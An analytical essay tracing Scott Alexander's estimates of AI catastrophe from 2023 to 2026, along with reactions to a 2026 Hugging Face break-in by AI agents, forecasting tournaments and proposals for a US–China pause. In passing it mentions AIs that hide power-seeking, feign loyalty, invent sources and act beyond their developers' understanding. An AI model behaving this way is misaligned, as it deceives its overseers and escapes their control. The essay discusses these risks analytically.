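In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander thought a company would not invent an incident that forced it to pause training, though he said he would take this back if the pause turned out to have another cause. He also criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the limited damage reassuring. If forecasters warn of a hurricane and the first cloud brings only light rain, Alexander wrote, nobody should conclude that the hurricane will be mild.

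People can also exaggerate what a warning shows. Shlegeris, whom Alexander quotes, objected to the claim that the attack proved current alignment techniques do not work. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied any alignment training to some of the models. He worried that people who overstated the case would look foolish when more evidence came out, which could make the next warning easier to dismiss.

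### What the break-ins caused

Much of what followed the Hugging Face attack would probably have happened in some form without it. The attack's clearest effects are OpenAI's pause, a bill, and a lawsuit. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AIs to be able to shut them down. Lieu cited the attack as a reason for the bill, according to *AI #179 Part 2*. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

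A kill switch would help only if someone knew when to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in June, but it did not understand what they were doing.

The National (2026) reported that Greg Casar, another member of Congress, called the incident "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory independent testing and disclosure. Alexander also welcomed a new version of a bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would make developers publish safety cases, report critical incidents and undergo audits. But he warned that it might be too soon to credit the attack for this, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* had indeed discussed the bill before the attack. The same article reports that Anthropic was already asking for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI.

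This makes it harder to say what caused *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The attack may have persuaded some people to sign, and it certainly made the letter's audience more receptive. But the letter is about AI that builds AI, not about hacking, and Alexander says that MIRI, protest groups and others had been working towards such a result.

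Pressure for a slowdown grew in early September. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who did not think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Two days after Sloan's post, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows Coxon's post with 169 million views. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) tells readers who have only recently begun to worry about the end of the world that Coxon's letter is probably the reason. The Hugging Face attack also contributed to the anxiety. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) compares a viral account of the attack to science fiction. He calls the debate that followed Coxon's letter absurd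 and irresponsible, though he thinks some anxiety about AI is rational.

*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also called for a slowdown in September and later listed five things he thought an AI law should include. Before the attack, Anthropic had already wanted the option of a pause, so the attack cannot have created this position. It may have made the position easier to take in public.

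Governments responded more weakly. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It has no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Sharing alerts would address one of the summer's failures, but that does not show that the break-ins led to the agreement.

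In September, President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By November, he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but still opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). His tone had changed more than his policy. Several months of warnings from the companies could explain the change just as well as the break-ins.

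### Whether this was a warning shot in Alexander's sense

The break-ins do not meet Alexander's definition. After September 11, the United States grounded civilian flights within hours and was at war in Afghanistan within a month. In March 2020, governments closed schools and told hundreds of millions of people to stay at home. Nothing comparable happened in 2026 after the attack in July or the resignation in September. As late as November, wennerberg (2026) described in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* how the audience at a book talk laughed at a question wennerberg asked about activists who fear extinction. In wennerberg's view, very few people outside a small community take such fears seriously.

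One audience at a talk by a critic of the technology industry is weak evidence about the public, and 169 million views suggest considerable interest. But the definition of a warning shot also requires a specific disaster or near-disaster to cause the fear, and the largest wave of alarm came from a resignation. That alarm is closer to what Alexander elsewhere calls a "fuzzy generic warning shot", a growing sense that AI is becoming too powerful too quickly.

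His threshold may be higher than it needs to be. A smaller scare can still be useful if it reaches the people who decide how fast to build AI, and in 2026 one reached many of them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the attack was new and asks why it made an impression when others had not. Evidently, the size of a failure isn't the only thing that affects whether people heed it.

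Friedman advised having a plan ready, and by 2026 people had only partly done so. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thinks the employees' letter calls for more work on designing a treaty, talking to China and checking that each side keeps its promises. Alexander quotes him as saying that little work exists on treaty design and that systems for checking compliance are hard to build. If the letter had come after a disaster on the scale of September 11, frightened governments would have had to act before much of this was ready.

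Alexander was nevertheless delighted by the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought it had raised humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points, and Alexander agreed. When Soares called it too little, too late, Alexander told him to "take the W".

Alexander finds it depressing that most people won't accept an obvious problem until it happens, but he also sees some hope in the fact that they pay attention once it does. He expects this to give humanity "a few extra chances along the way". He adds that this would not work with a real superintelligence, because it would understand the value of warning shots as well as anyone and try to prevent them.

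## From one in three to one in five, 2023 to 2025

Alexander's estimate fell from about 33% to about 20% within seven months of his March 2023 essay, and it was still about 20% in April 2025. He published several other percentages in the same period, some of which are easy to mistake for his p(doom).

| Date | Figure | What it is the chance of |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | about 33% | "we die" because of AI, with no deadline |
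| July 2023 | 33% | AI causing human extinction |
| October 2023 | about 20% | AI destroying the world |
| October 2023 | 50% or more | humanity dying out or declining severely within 100 years if nobody builds advanced AI |
| April 2025 | about 20% | doom from AI, not counting oligarchy |
| April 2025 | about 20% | events moving as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027* |
| September 2025 | 5, 15 or 30% | catastrophe from AI, as people in AI safety variously estimate it |

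When Alexander gave the first figure, 33%, on Astral Codex Ten, he thought humanity would probably survive, "at least for a little while", so the other 67% did not rule out a later catastrophe. In October, he wrote that he had "said before" that there was about a 20% chance of AI destroying the world. He had still given 33% in July, so his estimate probably dropped between then and October. But he could have been thinking of an older remark, since he admitted that his estimate went back and forth.

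The two wordings describe much the same disaster, so a change of question does not explain the lower number. The fall is also smaller than it looks. A 33% risk is odds of 1 to 2, and a 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4, so Alexander's odds halved. Christiano, who gives his own estimates to half a significant figure, allows for larger changes than that from one day to the next.

### The forecasting tournament

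One possible cause is a forecasting tournament whose results came out in July 2023. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and had 169 participants, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The rest were mostly experts on possible causes of extinction, such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same answers, as Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023).

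The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and the median AI expert said 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

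Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, while the tournament's figures ranged from 0.3% to 5%. "This study could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat," he wrote. He felt that it had taken away all his usual arguments for disagreeing with experts, and he asked whether it should force him to change his estimate.

Adopting the AI experts' 3% would have divided his odds by about 16, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would have divided them by about 130. By October he had halved them, so if the tournament was the reason, he moved only a small part of the way toward either forecast.

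Alexander also considered a compromise: acting as if the forecasters are right while continuing to report one's own estimate. This would avoid counting the experts' opinion twice, which would happen if Alexander moved towards the experts and a reader then averaged his estimate with theirs. Accepting the compromise would not by itself have changed the 33% he reported, so by October he had either rejected it or found another reason to lower his own estimate.

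### How much weight the forecasts deserve

There were good reasons not to defer completely. Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and he doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months of discussion while also answering many other questions. Several participants supported this in the comments. One said that only about a third of their group had joined in the discussions, and another put it at perhaps 20% after the first round. A software engineer who had signed up after reading about the tournament on Alexander's blog was surprised that the organisers seemed to have counted them as an expert. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which makes it harder to know whom the remaining experts represented.

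But one superforecaster remembered a lot of discussion about AI, none of which had persuaded anyone. Others told Alexander that he underestimated how hard it is to kill everybody. To reduce the population below 5,000, an AI would have to find the uncontacted tribes, the desert nomads and the billionaires in their bunkers. Another superforecaster, who had a doctorate in machine learning, thought that even if every government in the world tried to exterminate humanity, they would lack the tools. This participant also expected society to take decades to hand its power stations and factories over to AI.

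Alexander had already accepted much of this, which is why he thinks a world-killing AI would need nanotechnology or control of industry. An AI with either of those could probably also reach the bunkers, so the important disagreement is about whether any AI will become that powerful this century.

The tournament's forecasts of economic growth suggest how important this was. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance of annual growth above 15% by 2100, while the experts gave 25%. Suppose AI could cause extinction only in a world where it was powerful enough to produce such growth. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its growth figure then gives the risk in that world as about 14% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts.

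This calculation is crude because the medians come from separate questions, growth could have other causes, and an AI might kill everyone before the economy boomed. But it suggests that the two groups largely agreed about how dangerous very powerful AI would be and disagreed about whether it would exist. It also puts both groups much closer to Alexander's 20% than the headline figures do, since he assumes that powerful AI is likely.

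The forecasters' record on AI progress therefore matters, and so far it is poor. According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. A follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to results on standard AI tests that AI had since achieved, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. If they now raised their estimate of the chance of explosive growth to 50% and changed nothing else, the same crude calculation would give about a 7% risk of extinction.

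They would not have to do that, because an AI can pass difficult tests without transforming the economy. The reader who pointed out the growth forecasts expected superforecasters to keep finding reasons to predict little impact. The early results are also weak evidence of which participants were right about extinction. The people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions, so both groups were wrong about many of the same things.

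Skill at ordinary forecasting is also weak evidence that someone can tell a risk of 0.38% from one of 3%. Contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasting 0.38% for events with a 3% chance worsens a forecaster's average score by less than 0.001. Forecasting 60% for events with a 50% chance worsens it by 0.01, around 15 times as much. So a person can become a superforecaster while being careless with small probabilities. One of Alexander's readers had managed a superforecaster who often gave 0% to things that could realistically happen.

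Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, thought the question format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking about probability. A commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could change the results greatly.

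Alexander could reasonably have seen all this as a reason for a modest concession, and the timing fits. But the timing alone is weak evidence that he did, because his estimate already tended to fluctuate.

### The risk of never building AI

Alexander gave his October figure while writing about a debate on whether to pause AI development. Everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would help. Alexander himself added that a future without AI would also be dangerous.

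If people never build AI, Alexander expects the future to be "short and grim". He thinks they will most likely kill themselves with synthetic biology, for example by engineering a virus. If they avoid that, he expects economic stagnation, authoritarian government, mob rule and falling birth rates to make the world poorer and its institutions worse. He sees at least a 50% chance that, without AI, humanity will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years.

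Alexander doesn't usually worry much about these problems, because he thinks they will take a few generations to become critical and expects new technology to change the situation completely before then. But the only such technologies he could think of were AI and genetic enhancement, and he thought genetic enhancement would be even easier to ban than AI.

A reader had made a similar point in July, complaining that the tournament ignored the catastrophes that AI might prevent. Alexander's comparison includes them, but its two figures measure different things. The 20% is for the destruction of the world, with no deadline, while the 50% is for events within a century and includes a decline like Venezuela's, from which a country can recover. Alexander did not say how much of the 50% was extinction, which someone who cares mainly about extinction would need to know.

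Alexander thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much risk of social collapse. He therefore didn't conclude that people should build AI as fast as possible, even though the 20% risk from AI was lower than the 50% risk without it. Simple arithmetic supports him. If the 50% risk were spread evenly over a century, each year without AI would carry a risk of about 0.7%. A six-month pause would then add about a third of a percentage point of risk, so it would be worth having even if it only lowered the risk from AI from 20% to 19%. A 30-year delay would add about 19 points, almost as much as the whole risk from AI. Since he expects the other dangers to build up slowly, the first years would probably be safer than this, and a short pause would add even less risk.

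Alexander could imagine a delay of about thirty years at most. A forecasting tool he used put the singularity (the point at which AI transforms the world) in 2040, and drastic limits on computing power moved that date only to 2070. He thought governments would be unwilling to enforce a ban once people could train powerful AI on a laptop, which somewhat reassured him that a pause would end. But he also noted that California had more or less managed to ban building houses, which people a century ago might have thought impossible without a police state.

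None of this makes AI less likely to kill everyone, so the 50% cannot be a reason for the lower p(doom). The 50% does affect what someone with a p(doom) of 20% should want governments to do.

### *AI 2027* and the other 20%

By 2025, Alexander was working closely with people who were more worried than he was. He did much of the writing for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. On the day it came out in April 2025, he and Kokotajlo discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*.

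In the scenario, AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. By mid-2027, they do almost all of the research at the leading company. The company then finds inconclusive signs that its AIs are misaligned. For example, its lie detectors keep going off, but these could be false alarms.

From there the scenario has two endings. In one, the company goes back to an earlier, less capable model and builds up again using AIs whose written reasoning it can trust. This delays the company by a couple of months, but it solves alignment. In the other, the company applies a superficial fix that makes the warning signs disappear, then builds superintelligent AIs that only pretend to be loyal, which leads to disaster.

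Alexander told Patel that he saw only about a 20% chance of things moving as fast as the scenario. The pace was Kokotajlo's estimate. Alexander's median was slower, but he considered Kokotajlo's pace plausible enough that people should prepare for it.

This 20% refers to the speed of AI takeoff, not the risk of catastrophe, for which Alexander happened to give the same number. A fast takeoff could end well, as it does in one of the scenario's endings, and a slower one could still kill everyone.

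Later in the interview, Alexander said his p(doom) was "more like 20%", the lowest on the team. Kokotajlo's was 70%. Alexander joked that his might be lower partly because he was the only person on the team who wasn't a genius at forecasting.

He gave two main reasons for it. First, he thought people might get "something like alignment by default". In *AI 2027*, training for both success and good behaviour produces AIs that seek power and hide it. Alexander thought they might instead learn both lessons in the right combination, though he knew many people considered this very unlikely.

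Second, he expected AIs to get closer to solving alignment while people gradually lost control of them. If the AIs found a solution while people still had enough control to obtain it and check it, humanity would survive. He had no idea whether the solution or the loss of control would come first, and he thought much would depend on how careful the companies were.

Ignorance can be a reason for an estimate as low as 20% if there is more than one way to survive. Suppose alignment by default and winning the race are each 50% likely, and independent. The chance that both fail is then 25%, close to Alexander's figure.

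Kokotajlo's uncertainty leads him to a higher estimate because he thinks several things all have to go right. In his view, the United States has to slow down enough to work on alignment without letting China take the lead. The people who control the AIs must then agree to share power among themselves, and ideally with the rest of the government too. If three such steps were needed and each was two-thirds likely, the chance of survival would be about 30%, which matches his 70% estimate of doom. Neither man did this calculation, but it shows how two people about equally unsure of each step can reach estimates 50 percentage points apart.

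They may also have been counting different outcomes, which could explain some of the gap. When Kokotajlo explained his 70%, he included the danger of a "horrifying dictatorship or oligarchy". Alexander said his figure was for doom alone, and that the 80% of futures in which people survive included many he would not be happy about.

### What 2025 adds to the explanation

Alexander also said in the interview that he was more hopeful than he used to be, partly because language models had turned out much better than the AIs that alignment researchers once expected. This may be another reason his estimate has fallen since March 2023. Around 2015, Kokotajlo and others imagined that AGI would start as a program trained to win a huge range of video games, and that people would later teach it English and put it to work. Such an AI would have learned to pursue goals ruthlessly before it understood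 anything about people. Language models acquired a broad understanding of the world first, and companies are only now turning them into agents.

This explains why Alexander was less worried than he might have been ten years earlier, but it explains a drop in the second half of 2023 less well, because he had already given GPT's surprising usefulness as one of his reasons for optimism in March. He also warned that the shift towards agents could bring the old problems back.

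He makes the same point when he explains how training goes wrong. Some failures happen because the AI is too stupid to understand what its makers want. When someone asked GPT-3 whether bugs were real, it evaded the question by saying that nobody can truly know what is real. It had learned not to take sides on questions like whether God is real, and it applied the lesson to any question with similar wording. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

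Other failures happen because people reward the wrong thing. If the people who rate an AI's answers like sources but never check them, the AI learns to invent sources, and making it more intelligent will not fix the problem. Alexander expected this kind of failure to get much worse as companies trained agents mostly to succeed and only occasionally, perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the time, to be honest. If he was right, the better behavior of chatbots in 2025 gave him little reason to lower his estimate below 20%.

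The interview makes it less likely that the figure still depended on the tournament. Alexander told Patel that forecasters had usually underestimated how fast AI would advance. For example, Metaculus's date for advanced AI had moved from around 2050 to 2030 in about five years. If he had lowered his p(doom) in 2023 mainly out of respect for forecasters, their record should have given him a reason to raise it again. He stayed at 20% and defended the number with arguments about alignment.

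In September 2025, Alexander reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and mentioned a chance of "5 or 15 or 30 percent". He was describing the range of opinion among people who work on AI safety, not giving his own estimate. His April estimate of 20% falls within that range, so the review is consistent with it but doesn't confirm that he still held it. He next stated his view clearly in June 2026, when a dispute with someone who had misinterpreted his beliefs led him to list them on Astral Codex Ten.

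## The itemised estimate of June 2026

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 11 June 2026, Alexander gave separate estimates for several ways AI could ruin the future. He kept his 20% figure but defined it more exactly, as the chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. He assumes that such AIs would succeed, since people could no longer stop them.

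### What safety work is worth

The 20% assumes that companies keep putting about as much effort into safety as they do now. If they did only what normal business incentives encourage, Alexander would put the chance at 50%. His argument for the higher figure, much like MIRI's, is that training will probably give an AI values unlike ours, and that the AI would then want humans out of the way because they would try to shape the future to suit themselves.

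On these figures, today's extra effort reduces the odds of disaster from 1:1 to 1:4. Alexander does not explain the size of the reduction. His main argument for the lower figure is the one he made in 2023, that AIs no cleverer than the best human researchers might solve alignment before any AI reaches the point of no return. But someone has to give those AIs computing power, set them to work on alignment and check the results, and a company that cared only about next year's revenue might not bother.

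Alexander's optimism depends a good deal on companies doing more than the market rewards. If competition forced them back to the minimum, his estimate would rise to 50%, even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

He also thinks p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team that its company rushes and treats as an afterthought. He does not give the risk for either team. If the two figures lie equally far from his overall estimate, they are 10% and 30%, so the good team would make doom a third as likely.

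This is hard to reconcile with the 50% estimate. A company that treats its alignment team as an afterthought sounds much like one that follows only normal incentives. If so, giving it an excellent team would reduce the risk from 50% to 30%, which is still higher than the 20% Alexander expects from today's level of effort. The figures would be consistent if the 20-point reduction came from a change at one company while the rest of the field carried on as before, and the 50% described a world in which every company did the minimum. Or they may just be rough numbers that Alexander never checked against each other.

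### Other ways to lose the future

If the first AIs past the point of no return do not eliminate humanity, Alexander estimates a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential. This applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, so it adds 24 percentage points.

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminates humanity | 20% | 20% |
| Something else permanently curtails human potential | 30% of the other 80% | 24% |
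| Neither | 70% of the other 80% | 56% |

The first two rows add up to a 44% chance of a permanent catastrophe of either kind, though Alexander does not give this total himself. With only the minimum of safety work, the same calculation gives 65%.

The 24 points cover several disasters. Partly misaligned AIs might limit humanity's future for reasons of their own. AIs might faithfully serve a regime with abhorrent values. Or people might start a nuclear war or release a bioweapon on the way to superintelligence. A nuclear war or a bioweapon could kill everyone, so the 20% is not Alexander's whole estimate of extinction risk. He does not divide up the 24 points, so his total for extinction could be anywhere from 20% to 44%.

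Alexander worries that a company, a government or a faction within one might align a superintelligence to help it seize dictatorial power. But he cannot imagine a plausible way for a company to do this, because the chief executive would need help from people on the alignment team and from security staff whose job is to notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital executive getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. A government coup frightens him more, though he thinks Americans would have many chances to discover and prevent one.

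Alexander even expects most successful coups to turn out fine. A completely secure dictator in a world with plenty for everyone would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and people who settled around other stars would be out of reach. If so, most coups would not count towards the 24 points, and the other disasters must account for more of that total.

War is one possible cause of catastrophe, because a country about to lose the race to superintelligence might launch a nuclear attack on the country about to win. Alexander expects companies to train their own models hard against helping to make bioweapons, and he expects governments to ban publicly downloadable models after the first warning shot. But he gives a warning shot only a 50% chance, so that ban may never come. He adds that such models might become too expensive first.

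The 44% is higher than the 33% Alexander gave in March 2023, but he has not become more pessimistic, because the 33% was for death alone. The 44% is close to the 46% chance Christiano gave in 2023 that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future. It is also the figure to compare with the 70% Kokotajlo gave in his 2025 interview with Alexander, since that included dictatorship, so the gap between the two men was closer to 26 points than 50. The gap may have grown since. Alexander wrote in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that Kokotajlo gives about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Alexander's own estimate for that outcome is 20%.

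Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, 16 points less than the 56% of futures that escape permanent catastrophe. He reasons that if AI doesn't kill everyone and there is no permanent dictatorship or underclass, society will have plenty for everyone and superintelligent help with its remaining problems. He puts the chance of an AI-related underclass that lasts more than a generation at 20%. Removing a fifth of the 56% leaves 45%. Some of the remaining difference could come from futures in which powerful AI arrives too late to transform the world by 2100.

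The good and bad futures may also overlap. The world would also look like utopia to people today in only half of the 40%. The other half includes societies that keep everyone very happy with entertainment while giving up important parts of human life. Some people would call that a permanent loss of human potential, even if nobody living there agreed.

### Why a possible pause barely changes the 20%

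Alexander sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He mostly means a slowdown. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, and both would limit training to a rate that gave researchers time to test every generation of AI thoroughly. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years. He is less optimistic about a complete stop, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups get ahead outside either government's control.

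Alexander put the chance of such a deal at only 15% if the United States approached China today. China is behind and would gain from a delay, but specialists in Washington told him that China is a notoriously bad negotiating partner, and he expected the Trump administration to botch its side. The 40% is higher because a disaster, growing public unease or a new president could change the politics first. A company that stopped alone would achieve little. In a July post on Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, and might even speed it up if its researchers and computing power went to the leader.

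If a pause removed all the danger, a 40% chance of one would lower p(doom) from 20% to 12%. Alexander raised this point himself and gave two main reasons for not lowering his estimate. Pauses are more likely in futures that are already safer, because slow progress and warning shots help both diplomats and alignment researchers. A pause also mostly postpones the danger, perhaps for centuries, and delay alone doesn't lower a p(doom) that has no deadline.

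Alexander guessed that his real estimate was a few points above 20% if there is no pause, and a few points below 20% once he allowed for a possible pause. He rounded both to 20%, joking that "haters and losers" get angry at numbers as specific as 18%.

Suppose the risk is 22% without a pause and 18% overall. If r is the risk with a pause, then 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × r = 18%, so r is 12%. The simple calculation also gave 12%, but that was the risk across all futures, not just those with a pause. The value of r is sensitive to what "a few points" means. With 21% and 19%, r would be 16%, and with 23% and 17% it would be 8%.

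The figures do not show that a pause would cut the risk from 22% to 12%, because futures with a pause also differ from other futures in ways that the pause did not cause. Alexander explained in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a forecast of what happens if the Democrats win an election has the same limitation. The economy might do badly after they win only because it was already bad, which helped them win.

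Alexander's original 20% can be used to separate the two effects, because he chose it before he thought a pause was realistic. It can therefore be treated as the average risk if no pause were possible. If the futures that will not have a pause carry a 22% risk, the futures that will have one must carry a 17% risk before the pause's effect is counted.

| | Share of futures | Risk if no pause were possible | Risk allowing for a pause |
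|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with a pause | 40% | 17% | 12% |
| Futures without a pause | 60% | 22% | 22% |
| All futures | 100% | 20% | 18% |

On these illustrative numbers, the pause itself lowers the risk by five percentage points. The other five points of difference come from the circumstances that made the pause possible.

Alexander adjusts his estimate by only five points for a pause of 20 to 50 years, which seems too little. He thinks a good, well-equipped alignment team with years to work would improve the odds by 20 points over a mediocre team in a hurry, and a pause would provide those years. Unless most of the 20 points come from the team's skill and computing power, a pause should improve the odds by more than five points.

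A proposal that Alexander helped to write gives another reason to think so. In July, he presented the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal with China in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and put them in data centres that both could inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the top human geniuses. For roughly the next decade, those AIs would work on alignment in sealed buildings, where AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did.

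In 2023, Alexander expected a decade of genius-level AI to come about by itself. Plan A would create that decade by treaty, even if AI could otherwise go from useful to deadly in a year. A pause that guaranteed such a decade should matter a great deal to someone whose hopes depend on it.

MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that people would use the time well. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), he predicts that humans and AIs collaborating on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and that people would go ahead despite warnings. He sees some chance that the work would produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to stop altogether. If he is right, ten more years of research would lower the risk mainly by persuading leaders to stop.

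### The cost of waiting

Alexander "invented fake numbers" for the risks of a 30-year pause: a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with bioweapons, 5% that it does so with nuclear weapons, and 5% that society becomes so complex and dysfunctional that it declines into oblivion. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14%. His 2023 estimate implied about 19% for the same period, but it also included less final kinds of decline.

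Spread evenly over the 30 years, the new figures come to about 5% per decade. In the illustrative table, a pause lowers the risk from AI by five points, so a ten-year pause would add about as much risk as it removed, and a 30-year pause would add nearly three times as much. The comparison counts too much risk against long pauses, because some of the danger from bioweapons and nuclear war would exist during those years anyway. It also assumes that a longer pause does no more for alignment than a shorter one.

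Alexander still thinks a 30-year pause would probably do more good than harm, partly because it might make dictatorship less likely and might end early. He considers a pause of about five years an easy choice, and at the same rate it would carry a risk of about 2.5%. To justify waiting much longer, either the benefit to alignment would have to be bigger than his adjustment to p(doom) suggests, or the 24 points for other catastrophes would have to be much lower.

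A pause may not last that long. In his post on Plan A, Alexander's main worry about going slowly is that the deal will collapse. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, after Russia's war in Ukraine had led to its suspension, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Someone could also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed to build a dangerous military AI, which the AI Futures Project expects would take slightly more than a decade. Alexander concludes that people should plan to wait decades, not centuries. This weakens his earlier suggestion that a pause might put off the danger for centuries, but not his main point, because the danger returns when the pause ends.

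His 40% also covers only good pauses. A bad pause could let unused computing power pile up, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. It could also give the lead to countries that never stopped, or calm the public without slowing AI much. Alexander still supports campaigning for a pause, though nervously.

### Alexander's doubts about the number

Alexander admits that he may have worse reasons for staying at 20%. He might have accepted that a pause is possible without letting it change how worried he feels. Or he might be too attached to a number with "socially useful properties", such as not sounding too high or too low.

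Given these admissions, the unchanged 20% is weak evidence that nothing since 2023 has changed his mind. Between 2023 and 2026, he went from thinking a pause unrealistic to giving it a 40% chance, yet his published estimate stayed the same. His reasons for making only a small adjustment are sound, but rounding would have hidden a change that small anyway.

Alexander admits that he does not understand alignment techniques well, but he does not simply defer to people who do. He sees most alignment specialists on the pessimistic side, and most ordinary people, most other AI experts and common sense on the optimistic side. He gives the two sides about equal weight, so he keeps his own uninformed opinion.

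An even compromise between pessimists and optimists also tends to come out near 20%. If the pessimists say 50% and the optimists 5%, their odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 19, and the geometric mean is about 1 to 4.4, or 19%. With 80% and 1%, the same method gives 17%. Alexander did not calculate his estimate this way, but it is close enough to these results that it is hard to tell how much his arguments about alignment contribute beyond averaging the two sides' views.

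The optimists may also be less optimistic than Alexander assumes. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". But that outcome is broader than the one his 20% covers, and closer to the one the 44% covers.

Alexander gives a 66% chance that the arrival of superintelligence is closely connected with the universe being a simulation. If it is, knowing what the simulators want might predict some events better than normal forecasting. He argues that advanced civilisations would want to simulate the most important moment in history many times, so anyone who seems to live close to it is probably in one of the simulations. This possibility casts doubt on all his other estimates, but he does not adjust them for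 it, and it is hard to see how he could.

He invited readers to submit their own numbers, and promised to think hard about any on which all the smart people disagreed with him.

### After June 2026

Alexander does not appear to have published a new total since. The July break-in at Hugging Face gave him little reason to. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he called it neither new nor surprising in concept, and an event that someone already expects should hardly change their forecast. If, for example, he had thought such a break-in 95% likely in futures that end in disaster and 90% likely in the rest, seeing it happen would have raised a 20% estimate only to about 21%.

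The letter from AI company employees later that month affected him more, since he agreed with Kokotajlo that it had improved humanity's chances by a few points. Kokotajlo's group sorts responses to superintelligence into plans, from racing ahead to signing a treaty. It estimates how likely each plan is and how likely humanity is to survive under it, then combines the results. If the letter shifted ten points of probability from a plan with a 70% risk to one with a 30% risk, the total risk would fall by four points. That would lower 18% to 14%, which would be hard to round to 20%, but Alexander did not say what his new total was.

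People therefore still quote the old figures. In late November 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of Alexander's views on AI, put Alexander's estimate at between one in five and one in three (Pinker, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, 2026). The lower figure is Alexander's current estimate, from his June 2026 essay, but the higher one is from his March 2023 essay, and he had given it up three years before Pinker wrote.

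## Readers and critics on both sides of the number

Alexander promised to report the results of his June 2026 questionnaire on Astral Codex Ten within a few weeks, but he does not appear to have published them. A survey from February 2026 gives some idea of how well-informed readers might have answered. Its 59 respondents were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

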